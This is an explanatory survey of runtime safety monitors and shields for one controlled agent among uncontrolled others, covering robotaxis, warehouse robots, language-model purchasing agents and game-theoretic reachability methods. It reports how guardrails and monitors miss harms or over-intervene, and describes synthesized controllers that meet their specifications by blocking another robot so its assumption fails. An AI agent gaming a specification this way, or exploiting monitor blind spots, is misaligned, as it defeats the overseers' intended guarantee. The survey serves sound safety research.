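# Safety oversight of one AI agent among others it cannot control

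## One controlled agent among many: the setting

A runtime monitor watches an automated agent while it works and can block or replace the agent's next action. Control engineers call it a safety filter, researchers in formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems) call it a shield, and developers of language-model agents call it a guardrail. The monitor usually has power over only one agent, the *controlled agent* ("ego agent" in robotics papers). But the harm it has to prevent may depend on many *other agents*, which are people, vehicles, robots or programs that affect the outcome but that the monitor cannot control. What a monitor can achieve around these other agents depends heavily on what its designers assume about them.

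Robotaxis supply the most data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with 404 predicted by the human benchmark. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 88 and 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) offers a likely reason, based on crash reports that US operators of automated cars filed for 2021 to 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit someone else, while cars with human drivers did both about equally often. Software can keep a car from running into the vehicle ahead, but it can do much less to prevent the driver behind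 from hitting it.

For example, a warehouse robot might move shelves along aisles it shares with people and a second firm's robots. The monitor can stop only its own robot. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, lists warehouses among the places where a robot cannot observe what people intend and where its own movements may change what they do.

The last case involves only software. A purchasing agent, a language model that buys things on someone's behalf, negotiates with a seller's agent. The buyer's monitor can read the seller's messages but cannot inspect or halt the program that writes them. If the seller's agent promises a delivery that never comes, the buyer's agent may have done nothing unusual at any step.

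### States, actions and three sets

All three cases have the same structure, which Hu writes as one equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_e, u_o)

The state x(t) holds everything relevant at time t. On the road, that is positions and speeds, and in the shop it is the contents of the cart, the bank balance and the current offer. The monitor chooses only the controlled agent's action, u_e. The actions of all the other agents together are u_o, and f is the rule (physics, or the shop's software) that turns the current state and these actions into the next state.

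The *failure set* F contains the states in which the harm has happened. Engineers usually define it with a margin g(x), a number that measures the distance from harm and turns negative when harm occurs, so that F = {x : g(x) < 0}. For a car, g can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, such as a shopping agent for which g is the budget minus the cart total. Because F is defined by outcomes, a state can be in F however harmless the agent's text looks.

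The *assumption set*, Û_o(x), contains the actions by the others that the monitor prepares for. It is part or all of U_o, the set of everything they can do. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats it as a setting designers can adjust, from any possible action down to normal behaviour only. A small change can matter a good deal, as in a driving simulation from *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where an automated car meets a person crossing the road who may be on foot or on a Segway. In the model, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres a second either way along one axis, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres a second in one direction. A car prepared only for the pedestrian is therefore unprepared for most of the rider's possible speeds.

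The *safe set* Ω contains the states from which the controlled agent can avoid harm whatever the others do within the assumption set. In symbols:

Ω = {x : some policy for u_e keeps every later state out of F, for every u_o in Û_o}

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The larger Û_o is, the fewer states qualify as safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls a state dangerous if nothing has gone wrong yet but the surroundings can now force a failure whatever the agent does. Its example is a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks, in a wind that can push it off course. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind can turn either move into a crash, so a monitor must act before the drone enters that cell to rule out a crash.

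### What the second agent changes

With no other agent about, the check can be a matter of arithmetic. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the case of a train at position x and speed v that must stop before a point e. The train may accelerate at rate A for one control cycle of length T only if it could still brake in time afterwards, at braking rate B:

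x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

If the inequality fails, the monitor overrides the acceleration and makes the train brake. Every term in the formula describes the train or the track, and e does not move.

Suppose a person takes the place of the stopping point, 3 metres ahead of the warehouse robot. The robot travels at 2 metres a second, can brake at 2 metres a second squared, and makes a decision every half second. If it carries on for one more cycle and then brakes, it needs 2 metres to stop. If the person stands still, the robot stops with a metre to spare. If the person walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second, the two collide after about 0.9 seconds, with the robot still moving at about 1.2 metres a second, even though it acted the same way in both cases. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped half a metre from the walker.

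So whether "carry on" is a safe action depends on how Û_o and F are defined. The monitor has to brake now if Û_o includes walking towards the robot, but can let the robot continue if it includes only standing still. If F counts a person walking into a stopped robot as a failure, even stopping is not enough, which suggests why nobody can promise absolute safety without controlling the other agents.

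The purchasing agent is in much the same position. A $40 payment is harmless if the seller ships the goods and a loss if not. The shop that Pandya and colleagues simulated had no seller's agent, so the cart total depended on the buyer's agent alone. In terms of the equation, u_o was empty, so the results from that shop do not cover cases where the outcome also depends on another agent.

### The parts of a monitor

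Bajcsy and Fisac split a monitor into three parts. The *fallback* π_f(x) is a policy that aims only at avoiding harm and ignores the task, such as braking. The *check* Δ(x, u) gives a positive number if the fallback would still work after action u, and a negative one if it would not. An *intervention rule* φ connects the two, and in its simplest form it is a switch:

φ(x, u) = u, if Δ(x, u) > 0

φ(x, u) = π_f(x), if Δ(x, u) ≤ 0

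The switch works because the monitor checks what could follow an action as well as the action itself. Suppose the fallback can keep the present state safe. If the proposed action passes the check, it leads by definition to a state where the fallback still works. If it fails, the fallback takes over, and it was already known to work. Either way, the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bajcsy and Fisac state the result as a theorem: harm never occurs, however bad the controlled agent's proposals are, provided that the fallback can keep the starting state safe and that the others stay inside Û_o. This *conditional guarantee* also requires f to be right, since a shield cannot avert a danger that its model leaves out, as Könighofer and colleagues stress. The theorem holds even for a clumsy fallback, but a clumsy fallback can keep fewer states safe, so the monitor has to intervene more often.

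In simulated driving, Pandya and colleagues trained a check to recognise whether the very next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a recovery policy. When the recovery policy was in control throughout, it brought 82% of drives safely to the goal. As a fallback behind the check, it barely improved the success rate, because the check triggered too late for recovery. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a safe switch needs in practice: enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching, a region from which recovery is known to be possible, and rules for handing control back.

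A switch is only one way to intervene. It leaves the controlled agent the most freedom, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that an agent which keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set will make the controls flip back and forth. They describe an alternative, which is to compute the smallest correction that satisfies the safety condition in every cycle. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that falls between the two. It measures how much room would be left if the vehicle started braking now, and when that is below a threshold, it mixes the proposed command with braking in a fixed ratio.

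A language-model agent usually falls back on refusing, which is not always safe. In Pandya and colleagues' shop, the cart starts over budget and checkout comes after a fixed number of steps, so an agent that does nothing fails. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds asking a person as a third choice, alongside executing and refusing. Robots can have cruder protection that works without their learned policy. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends such barriers, for example a safety-rated stop or an independently enforced speed limit, and proposes reporting the share of critical hazards that have one.

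### Permitting beforehand, correcting afterwards

The monitor described so far corrects an action after the agent proposes it. It can also act earlier, by giving the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. Könighofer and colleagues call the correction post-shielding and the list pre-shielding.

If the monitor gives the agent a list of safe actions, the agent can pick whichever serves its task best, but its software has to be able to accept the list. Overwriting the agent's action works with almost any agent, but while the agent is still learning, it explores more slowly and may credit a reward to the action it proposed when the monitor executed a different one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest substituting an action close to the original and tying the reward to the action that was executed.

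Nobody can list every safe action for an agent that writes text, because its possible actions include every string of words up to some length. A list can still work at a higher level, for example by naming the shops the agent may visit or the sums it may spend. Lists and corrections both work less well when their information is stale, because the other agents keep acting in the meantime. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) designs both to withstand the longest delay the designer expects. No shield of either kind exists for a state with no safe actions left. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement where possible.

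### Two kinds of error

A monitor can intervene when nothing bad would have happened (a *needless intervention*) or let through an action that ends in harm (a *missed harm*).

Missed harm is easier to count. For robotaxis the measure is crashes per million miles, and Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes against a human benchmark of 3.77. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so some are crashes that no monitor in the robotaxi could have prevented. It also reflects the performance of the whole car, including its ordinary driving software, so it is only a rough measure of any monitor inside. In a warehouse the equivalent is contacts with people or machines per hour of operation, and for the purchasing agent it is the share of runs that end in a loss. Pandya and colleagues' guardrail kept the cart under $50 for seven of eight starting carts, but eight is too small a sample to conclude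 much.

Needless interventions leave no such record, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers instead measure lost time, or use simulation to check what would have followed. Hu and colleagues measured lost time in the example of the person crossing the road, across 1,000 trials. A car that assumed the person was the likelier type finished in 4.5 seconds on average and failed in 11% of trials. A car that prepared for both types throughout never failed but took 6.3 seconds.

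Pandya and colleagues used simulation to measure how often a monitor rejected actions when the best possible recovery would still have kept the car safe. GPT-5, a 2025 model that they ran with minimal reasoning and no special training, rejected 94% of these actions, yet 59% of its drives still ended in failure. A poor monitor can therefore both intervene needlessly and fail to keep the car safe. Their own trained guardrail rejected 1% of the recoverable actions, but it overestimated its ability to recover and caught only 56% of the actions that did lead to failure. They note that the number of interventions alone is a poor measure of a monitor, because a weak driver needs many.

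In a warehouse, overcaution shows up as stops when nobody was on course for a collision, and as the minutes lost to them. In the purchasing agent, it shows up as refusals of sound purchases and unnecessary questions to the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* treats constant interruption as a real drawback because it erodes the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent.

Designers can often trade one error for the other by adjusting a single number. Cano Córdoba's shield for automated parking intervenes only when the estimated risk of a collision exceeds a threshold, and *SAFETY SENTRY* has a comparable threshold for when to execute, ask or refuse. The assumption set also affects this trade-off, because it determines which futures the check considers at all. Designers choose it from three broad families. A *worst-case model* lets the others take any action they are physically capable of, including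 the most harmful, so that Û_o = U_o. A *bounded assumption* limits Û_o to behaviour that someone has judged reasonably foreseeable. A *cooperative model* assumes that the others will help avoid harm.

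## What can be guaranteed without control of the others

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car cannot guarantee absolute safety. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has no such action, because it cannot brake or steer out of the way if one of them swerves into it. Any motorway with more than two lanes will put a car in that position sooner or later, so a car could be sure of avoiding it only by staying parked.

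In the notation of the previous section, if F contains every collision and Û_o contains everything the neighbours could physically do, then the safe set Ω contains no state in which the car is surrounded by traffic. A guarantee therefore requires counting fewer collisions as failures, preparing for fewer actions by the others, or accepting a small probability of harm.

### Weaker guarantees, roughly from most to least demanding

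*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. A robot that never enters such a state never collides. The warehouse robot from the previous section needs 1 metre to stop from its speed of 2 metres a second. In a corridor too narrow for turning, a collision is therefore inevitable once the wall ahead is less than a metre away. At twice the speed, the robot would need 4 metres. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the general rule that the region grows with the square of the speed.

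The definition takes the motion of the obstacles into account, which works well for a wall or a machine on a fixed timetable. With people, the designer has to decide which of their possible movements to count, and counting all of them brings back the motorway problem. The calculation is also hard. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either rule out too many states or fail to give a proper guarantee, and its own method achieves safety for all time in only two special cases.

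*Passive safety* requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens. If the warehouse robot stops half a metre short of an approaching person and the person then walks into it, the robot was still passively safe.

A robot can meet this standard and still be a hazard, for instance by stopping just beyond a blind corner, where someone running round it cannot avoid the robot. The stricter standard of *passive friendly safety* requires the robot to stop in time and to leave the others enough room to stop. If they have enough room and run into the robot anyway, it has still met this stricter standard.

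On a motorway, even passive safety is too demanding. A car at 30 metres a second that brakes at 6 metres a second squared takes 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. A neighbour at the same speed could cover 150 metres in that time, so if neighbours may head in any direction, the car needs 225 metres clear all round. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that is *never the cause* of an accident. It must drive with reasonable care, which includes making up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but it is not responsible for a crash that another driver alone causes. For example, a car on a single-lane road that keeps a safe distance from the one ahead is not at fault if the car behind runs into it. But assigning the cause takes judgement. If two cars are climbing a hill and the front one rolls back into the other, most people would blame the front car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety,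 the model that turns such judgements into formulas, is discussed later with the bounded assumptions.

A *bounded probability of harm* can cover every crash, whoever caused it, but it doesn't guarantee that none will happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and propose a target of one per billion hours for self-driving cars. It is difficult to show that a car meets this target. They prove that a car with an accident probability of p per hour has at least a 13% chance of driving 1/p hours without an accident, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that its accident probability is below p. For their target, 1/p is a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. That is more than a hundred times the distance Waymo's cars had covered by mid-2026, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

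Simulation is cheaper than road testing, but a new driving style may confuse human drivers in ways that the simulator leaves out. Road data has the same problem, since other drivers respond to how the car drives. A statistical guarantee therefore also depends on the assumption that the others will keep behaving as they did during the test.

### What the proofs about ground robots establish

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives the most detailed proofs of passive and passive friendly safety. The proofs use KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They cover every possible run of the model, for any values of its speeds, delays and braking rates, rather than only the situations someone tested.

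For passive safety, they assume very little about the others. An obstacle may move in any direction and change course at every step, provided that its speed never exceeds a known limit V. The robot starts at rest and drives forward in arcs. It accelerates at no more than A, can brake at rate b, and makes a decision at least every ε seconds. At speed v, it may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

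v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The rest covers one more cycle at full acceleration and the longer braking that would follow. If the distance is too short, the robot brakes along its current curve, which passed an earlier safety check.

Passive friendly safety adds V²/2b_o + τV to the required distance, which gives an obstacle moving at its top speed V enough space to react and stop. The designer must therefore also know the obstacle's longest reaction time, τ, and its weakest braking, b_o. The theorem covers every choice the robot might make, but for the obstacle it shows only that some way of stopping without a collision exists, not that the obstacle will take it.

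The extra protection requires the warehouse robot to keep more clearance. Suppose the robot holds its speed for one more half-second cycle, so that A is zero. It then needs 2 metres of clearance from a shelf. Passive safety around people who walk at up to 1.5 metres a second requires 4.25 metres. Passive friendly safety requires 6.5 metres if those people may take a second to react and then slow down at 1.5 metres a second squared.

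In a tight space, the robot has to slow down to keep the guarantee. Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot whose maximum acceleration A and braking b are both 1 metre per second squared, with a control cycle of 0.05 seconds. If a stationary obstacle is 1.25 metres away, the robot may travel at 1.48 metres per second. If the obstacle can move at 1 metre per second, the formula for passive safety cuts this to about 0.77. If the obstacle can move fast enough, the permitted speed falls to zero.

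Passive safety can also require the robot to brake when someone is close behind it, even though driving on would take it out of danger. Mitsch and colleagues therefore introduce *passive orientation safety*, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it could see when it chose its path, but requires it to always be able to stop within the area it can see. The idea suits roads with lanes, but it doesn't cover crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind.

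The team also extended passive safety to robots with imperfect sensors and brakes, as long as the errors have known bounds. For example, the required distance increases by the maximum error in the robot's measured position. No such correction exists for an obstacle that moves faster than V, because the proof does not cover that case.

### When every agent carries a shield

Computer scientists write a conditional guarantee as ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, meaning that component C ensures G, provided that A holds. For the ground robot, A is the speed limit on obstacles and G is passive safety. If the other agents have monitors too, one agent's guarantee can serve as the next agent's assumption:

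⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

Here C₁ assumes nothing, and if every step holds, the components together ensure the overall property φ. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies shielding to ten simulated cars in a line, numbered from back to front. Cars 1 to 9 have shields. Car 10, at the front, can drive in any way within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. Every gap between neighbouring cars must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

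The first attempt required each car to keep its distance from the car ahead, and it failed because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. In this model, a collision leaves both cars immobile. If car 4 hit car 5, car 5 could no longer control its distance from car 6, so no shield could guarantee that distance. The solution was to make car 5's guarantee conditional on car 4 not hitting it, which car 4's own shield ensures. Car 1 has no car behind it, so its guarantee needs no such condition.

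Separate shields also take much less time to compute than a single shield for the whole group. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, the separate shields took 3 seconds and the single shield took 78 minutes. With the full 200 metres, the researchers stopped computing the single shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete.

The agents' promises must not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two robots at a narrow doorway each promise to stay out if the other stays out. If both enter at once, they collide, though neither has broken its promise. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem in a line of cars by letting each car rely only on the cars behind it.

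If a person without a shield drives car 4, the guarantee that car 5 won't be hit from behind no longer holds. The proofs for the cars further forward also fail, because they depend on the same chain. The cars behind car 4 lose less, because their shields already allow the car ahead to accelerate or brake in any way within the model's limits. However, a collision further forward might stop that car more abruptly than the model allows.

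The safety of a single controlled car in ordinary traffic depends partly on the driver behind it. The car's designer can assume that this driver will brake in time, though nobody enforces this, or can leave collisions from behind out of the guarantee. If every driver met the assumptions, no car would hit the one ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this for a single lane and call the result "utopia".

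The dependence on other shields is less obvious when agents divide up the safe actions in advance. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) starts from a central shield that lists the safe combinations of actions, and splits it into a separate list for each agent so that the agents can choose without communicating. At the doorway, the algorithm might begin with both robots waiting, which is safe. It can then add "enter" to robot 1's list, because robot 2 can only wait. Adding "enter" to robot 2's list as well would allow both to enter together, so the algorithm rejects that addition, which leaves robot 1 with right of way.

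If robot 2 has no shield, it may enter anyway, and the two can collide even though robot 1 chose an action from its safe list. That action is safe only when a shield also restricts robot 2. A monitor that controls robot 1 alone would have to assume that robot 2 might enter, so it could no longer let robot 1 enter freely.

The method works very well when every agent has a shield. In Melcer and colleagues' grid worlds, two agents have 25 possible combinations of moves. The central shield permitted 23.3 of them on average and the separate shields permitted 22.1, so the separate shields restricted the agents only slightly more. Shielded agents had no safety violations in testing, while unshielded agents in the hardest setting averaged 116 over 100 test episodes. But in each test either all the agents had shields or none did, so the results do not show how a shielded agent would fare beside an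 unshielded one.

The team wrote several seriously buggy models of the surroundings before they had an accurate one. Their later paper, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses no such model and lets the agents learn their shields from experience. This greatly reduces violations but no longer guarantees that there will be none.

### Keeping a promise by making the others break theirs

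A robot that never moves can satisfy many safety rules, so designers usually also want proof that it can get something done. That proof tends to require stronger assumptions about the other agents. When Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot can cross an intersection, assuming a speed limit for the other vehicle was no longer enough. They also had to assume a minimum speed, because a vehicle that parked on the crossing could block the robot forever.

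A specification that assumes the other agents will behave well has a loophole. The statement "if the others behave well, the goal is met" is logically true whenever they do not, so the controlled agent can satisfy the specification by preventing them from behaving well.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in a maze of six cells, three wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so robots can only move between the rows through the middle column. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot, which nobody controls, has the lower left and upper right corners to visit. If the second robot could do anything, it could stay in the middle column and make the task impossible. The designer therefore assumes that it will keep visiting its own two corners,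 and so will always clear the passage eventually.

The researchers gave this problem to slugs, a standard tool for *reactive synthesis*, which means generating a controller automatically from a logical specification. In the resulting strategy, the controlled robot waits for the other to move to the upper row, then goes to the lower left corner and stays there. The second robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied, even though the controlled robot never completes its own task. In every maze of this type that they tried, the standard algorithm produced a strategy that blocked the other robot.

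The remedy is to require a *non-conflicting* strategy. The controlled robot must still reach its goals whenever the other does, and it must also, at every point, leave the other some way to fulfil the assumption. In the maze, the controlled robot now waits for the second robot to go up, then moves into the middle behind it. Once the second robot has reached its upper right corner, the controlled robot goes up too and turns left to its own goal. They return in the same way.

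To enforce this rule, the algorithm has to check whether the second robot's corner remained reachable, because a robot that never reached its corner may have been blocked or may have chosen not to go. On the original mazes, this took about ten times as long as the standard method and gave much larger strategies, with 46 states instead of 10 in the smallest maze. But the standard method's smaller strategies were of little use, because they succeeded only by blocking the other robot.

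Majumdar and colleagues deal with assumptions that something will *eventually* happen. A similar loophole can arise in the safety check from the previous section, which requires the fallback to work for every action in Û_o. Suppose Û_o includes only actions that let the driver behind keep a two-second gap. If the controlled car cuts in so sharply that no such action exists, Û_o is empty, and the manoeuvre passes the check automatically because it has made the assumption impossible to meet. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's guarantee covers only sellers who keep to the delivery terms, the agent could satisfy it by placing an order on terms that no seller could keep.

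Passive friendly safety gives some protection against this because it requires the robot to leave the others a way to avoid the collision. Both remedies depend on knowing what the others can do. In the maze, a non-conflicting strategy may leave the second robot only one route to its goal. If that robot must first return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery, a need the model omits, the strategy blocks it.

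## Preparing for the worst the others could do

Control engineers treat the worst-case model, in which the other agents may do anything physically possible, as a game between two players. The controlled agent tries to stay out of the failure set F, and an opponent tries to force it in. If there are several other agents, the model treats them as a single, perfectly coordinated opponent. Few pedestrians try to cause a collision, but an action that is safe against one who does is also safe against one who is distracted, mistaken or hard to predict, so the monitor does not need to distinguish between them.

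### The Isaacs equation

The central equation bears the name of Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who studied pursuit games in the 1950s. Hu writes it with the controlled agent's action u_e and the opponent's action u_o:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_e of min over u_o of V(f(x, u_e, u_o)) }

V(x) is the *safety value* of state x, the smallest margin the controlled agent will have from now on if both sides play as well as they can. The right-hand side is easiest to read from the inside out. The next state is f(x, u_e, u_o), and V of that state is the smallest margin from then on. "Min over u_o" means that the opponent picks the action that minimizes this margin. "Max over u_e" means that the controlled agent picks the action that leaves it the largest margin after the opponent's reply. The outer min compares the result with g(x), the current margin, because a collision now counts even if later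 margins are large.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer usually starts from V = g and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set Ω. No larger safe set is possible under the same assumptions, since the opponent can force a failure from any other state. V also determines the monitor's fallback, which is the action that achieves the maximum, and its check, which passes a proposed action if V stays at zero or above after the worst reply.

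The order of "max" and "min" matters because it determines whether the agent or its opponent chooses first. Suppose the warehouse robot has to drive through one of two gaps between shelves, and a person can step into either. If the robot commits first and the person sees its choice, the person can always block it, whereas a robot that chooses second can take the other gap. In the Isaacs equation, the opponent chooses second, knowing the agent's action within the same time step. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) point out in *ISAACS* that a single policy for the controlled agent therefore has to work against every policy the opponent might use. Real people cannot react within a few hundredths of a second, so the modeled opponent is more capable than they are. The opposite order would be worse, because the agent's safety would then depend on knowing the others' next move in advance.

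### A pursuit through five cells

A small game shows how the safe set depends on the assumption. A corridor has five cells in a row, with the exit at cell 1. The controlled agent starts in cell 2, 3 or 4, and a pursuer starts in a higher-numbered cell. They take turns, with the agent moving one cell and then the pursuer moving up to k cells. The agent is caught if the pursuer lands on its cell, and safe once it reaches the exit. Moving towards the pursuer never helps, so the agent always heads for the exit.

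There are six possible starting positions:

| Agent's cell | Pursuer's cell | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 4 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 5 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | 5 | safe | safe | caught |
| 3 | 4 | safe | caught | caught |
| 4 | 5 | safe | caught | caught |
| **Safe positions** | | **6** | **4** | **3** |

From cell 2, the agent leaves before the pursuer can move, so k makes no difference.

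With k = 1, the pursuer is never fast enough to catch the agent, so all six positions are safe. For example, if the agent starts in cell 4 and the pursuer in cell 5, the agent moves to 3 and the pursuer to 4, then the agent moves to 2 and the pursuer to 3, and then the agent leaves.

With k = 2, a pursuer in the cell next to the agent wins at once. If the agent is in cell 3 and the pursuer in cell 4, the agent moves to cell 2, and the pursuer moves two cells and lands on it. The same happens if they start in cells 4 and 5. But if the agent is in cell 3 and the pursuer in cell 5, the agent moves to cell 2, the pursuer reaches only cell 3, and the agent escapes.

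With k = 3, the pursuer can also get from cell 5 to cell 2 in one turn, so that position is lost too. Only the three positions next to the exit remain.

The Isaacs equation gives the same answers. Let g be the number of empty cells between the agent and the pursuer, or −1 if they share a cell, and let reaching the exit count as a large positive number. Take k = 2, with the agent in cell 3 and the pursuer in cell 5. After the agent moves to 2, the pursuer can stay in 5, go to 4 or go to 3, which leaves two, one or no empty cells. The equation takes the minimum of these, so the smallest margin is 0, just enough for the position to count as safe. If the pursuer starts in cell 4 instead, it can land on the agent, and the value is −1.

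In a longer corridor, a position can also be lost because the pursuer can force the agent from it into another lost position. With six cells and k still 2, suppose the agent is in cell 4 and the pursuer is in cell 6. The pursuer can't catch the agent on its first turn, but it can reach cell 4 while the agent is in cell 3, and that position is already lost. A solver therefore has to go through the positions repeatedly, crossing out those from which the pursuer can force the agent into a position already crossed out.

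The agent is equally capable in every column of the table. Only the assumption about how far the pursuer can move changes, and going from k = 1 to k = 3 halves the safe set. A monitor that assumes three cells at a time when the pursuer moves only one will keep the agent out of three safe positions. If the pursuer can move two cells and the monitor assumes one, it will let the agent enter two positions where it can be caught.

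### Solving larger games

The same method works for a car if the engineer divides its possible positions, speeds and headings into a fine grid and treats each cell like a position in the corridor. The continuous-time version is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. According to the overview by Wang and colleagues, the standard numerical methods converge to the true solution as the grid gets finer. For small problems, the result is the closest practical approximation to the largest safe set, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the grid and the vehicle model.

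The obstacle is the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Hsu and colleagues solved a game for a small simulated car with five state variables, and needed about 91 million cells, or about 39 per dimension, and 0.7 gigabytes. Each pedestrian adds at least two coordinates, so at the same resolution one pedestrian would raise the requirement to about a terabyte, and a second would raise it to more than a thousand terabytes. Wang and colleagues give six dimensions as the limit on standard hardware, and Hu puts the practical limit at seven, which the car and one pedestrian already reach.

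Researchers in formal methods solve the same kind of game when they compute a shield. Their models usually have a finite number of states from the start, like the corridor or the drone among city blocks, so the answer is exact for the model and covers every possible run. The researchers can also state richer requirements in *temporal logic*, a language for rules about what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. Each added agent still multiplies the number of states, as it did in Brorholt and colleagues' joint shield.

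A *control barrier function* avoids solving the whole game. The designer proposes a function h that is zero or positive only in states outside F, and then proves that the agent can always keep it that way. In the *robust* version, the agent's action has to satisfy this condition at every step:

min over u_o of h(f(x, u_e, u_o)) ≥ β(h(x))

β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and, in the version described here, β(r) ≤ r. If β(r) = 0.8r and h is currently 10, h must still be at least 8 after the worst reply. The agent can therefore approach the edge of the region only gradually. Of the actions that meet the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposed action. If every point in the region has an action that meets the condition, the agent never leaves the region, and the proof holds against every opponent within the assumption set.

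Finding a good h is difficult. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that many designs are too conservative because they subtract an upper bound on the harm a disturbance could do, instead of working out the worst reply to each action. As a result, they often certify only part of the largest safe set. A design can also be too permissive. In a race-track example with no opponent, from Wang and colleagues' overview, one common construction counted many unsafe states as safe because it ignored the limits on how hard the car could accelerate and turn.

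Oh and colleagues prove that the exact safety value V is a robust barrier function and that it covers the entire largest safe set. In principle, a designer can therefore have the gradual corrections of a barrier function without giving up any safe states. But the designer still has to compute V, which for most robots is too large to compute on a grid.

### Training against a learned adversary

Researchers usually get around the size limit by training neural networks on simulated games. ISAACS, a method by Hsu and colleagues, trains three networks together. A *critic* estimates V, a controller learns to stay safe, and an adversary learns to make the controller fail. The adversary updates more often than the controller, which preserves the adversary's advantage of moving second. The controller also plays against a selection of earlier adversaries so that it doesn't learn to beat only the latest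 one.

In ISAACS the opponent is a *disturbance*, which is anything unknown but bounded that affects the motion, such as wind or an error in the model. The mathematics is the same as for another agent. Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on their five-dimensional car, on a straight road with obstacles, because they could still compare the networks with the grid solution. The critic rarely classified unsafe states as safe (1.4%), which is the dangerous error, but it classified safe states as unsafe much more often (20.4%). Against the strongest adversary from the grid, the controller failed to stay safe from 10.4% of the states where a perfect controller would have succeeded.

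They then compared three ways to use the networks as a monitor, again with the grid's adversary attacking. Every trial started from one of 395 states where the learned fallback could keep the car safe but the ordinary driving software would fail.

The simplest monitor intervened when the critic's estimate turned negative, and it kept the car safe in 94% of trials. Another simulated what would happen if the fallback took over and the learned adversary attacked, which raised the figure to 99%. The most careful monitor calculated the whole region the car could end up in under any disturbance within the limits, rather than using the learned adversary, and intervened if that region touched an obstacle. With a horizon of 50 steps, or five seconds, it kept the car safe in every trial.

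Only this last monitor comes with a proof, because simulating a learned adversary can make a monitor overconfident if the real opponent might find an attack that the network missed. In 12% of the states where the controller failed against the true worst case, the simulation with the learned adversary predicted that it would be safe. A poor controller only makes the monitor intervene more than necessary. The proof covers only the simulated horizon. It extends indefinitely if the car can reach, within that horizon, a region where a known controller can keep it safe permanently. The monitor with the proof also intervened more often than the one that simulated the learned adversary.

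Later methods handle more complicated robots, but their proofs are weaker. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that their training method will settle into a balance between controller and adversary if it starts close enough to one, but a very different attack might still succeed. They tested the method on a four-legged robot with 36 state variables while pulling on it with varying force.

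Oh and colleagues use a learned V as a barrier function. In simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk forward while an adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons, at any point and in any direction. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials. Their proof for the learned version covers only adversaries sufficiently similar to the trained adversary, and it holds only if none of those similar adversaries is stronger than the trained one.

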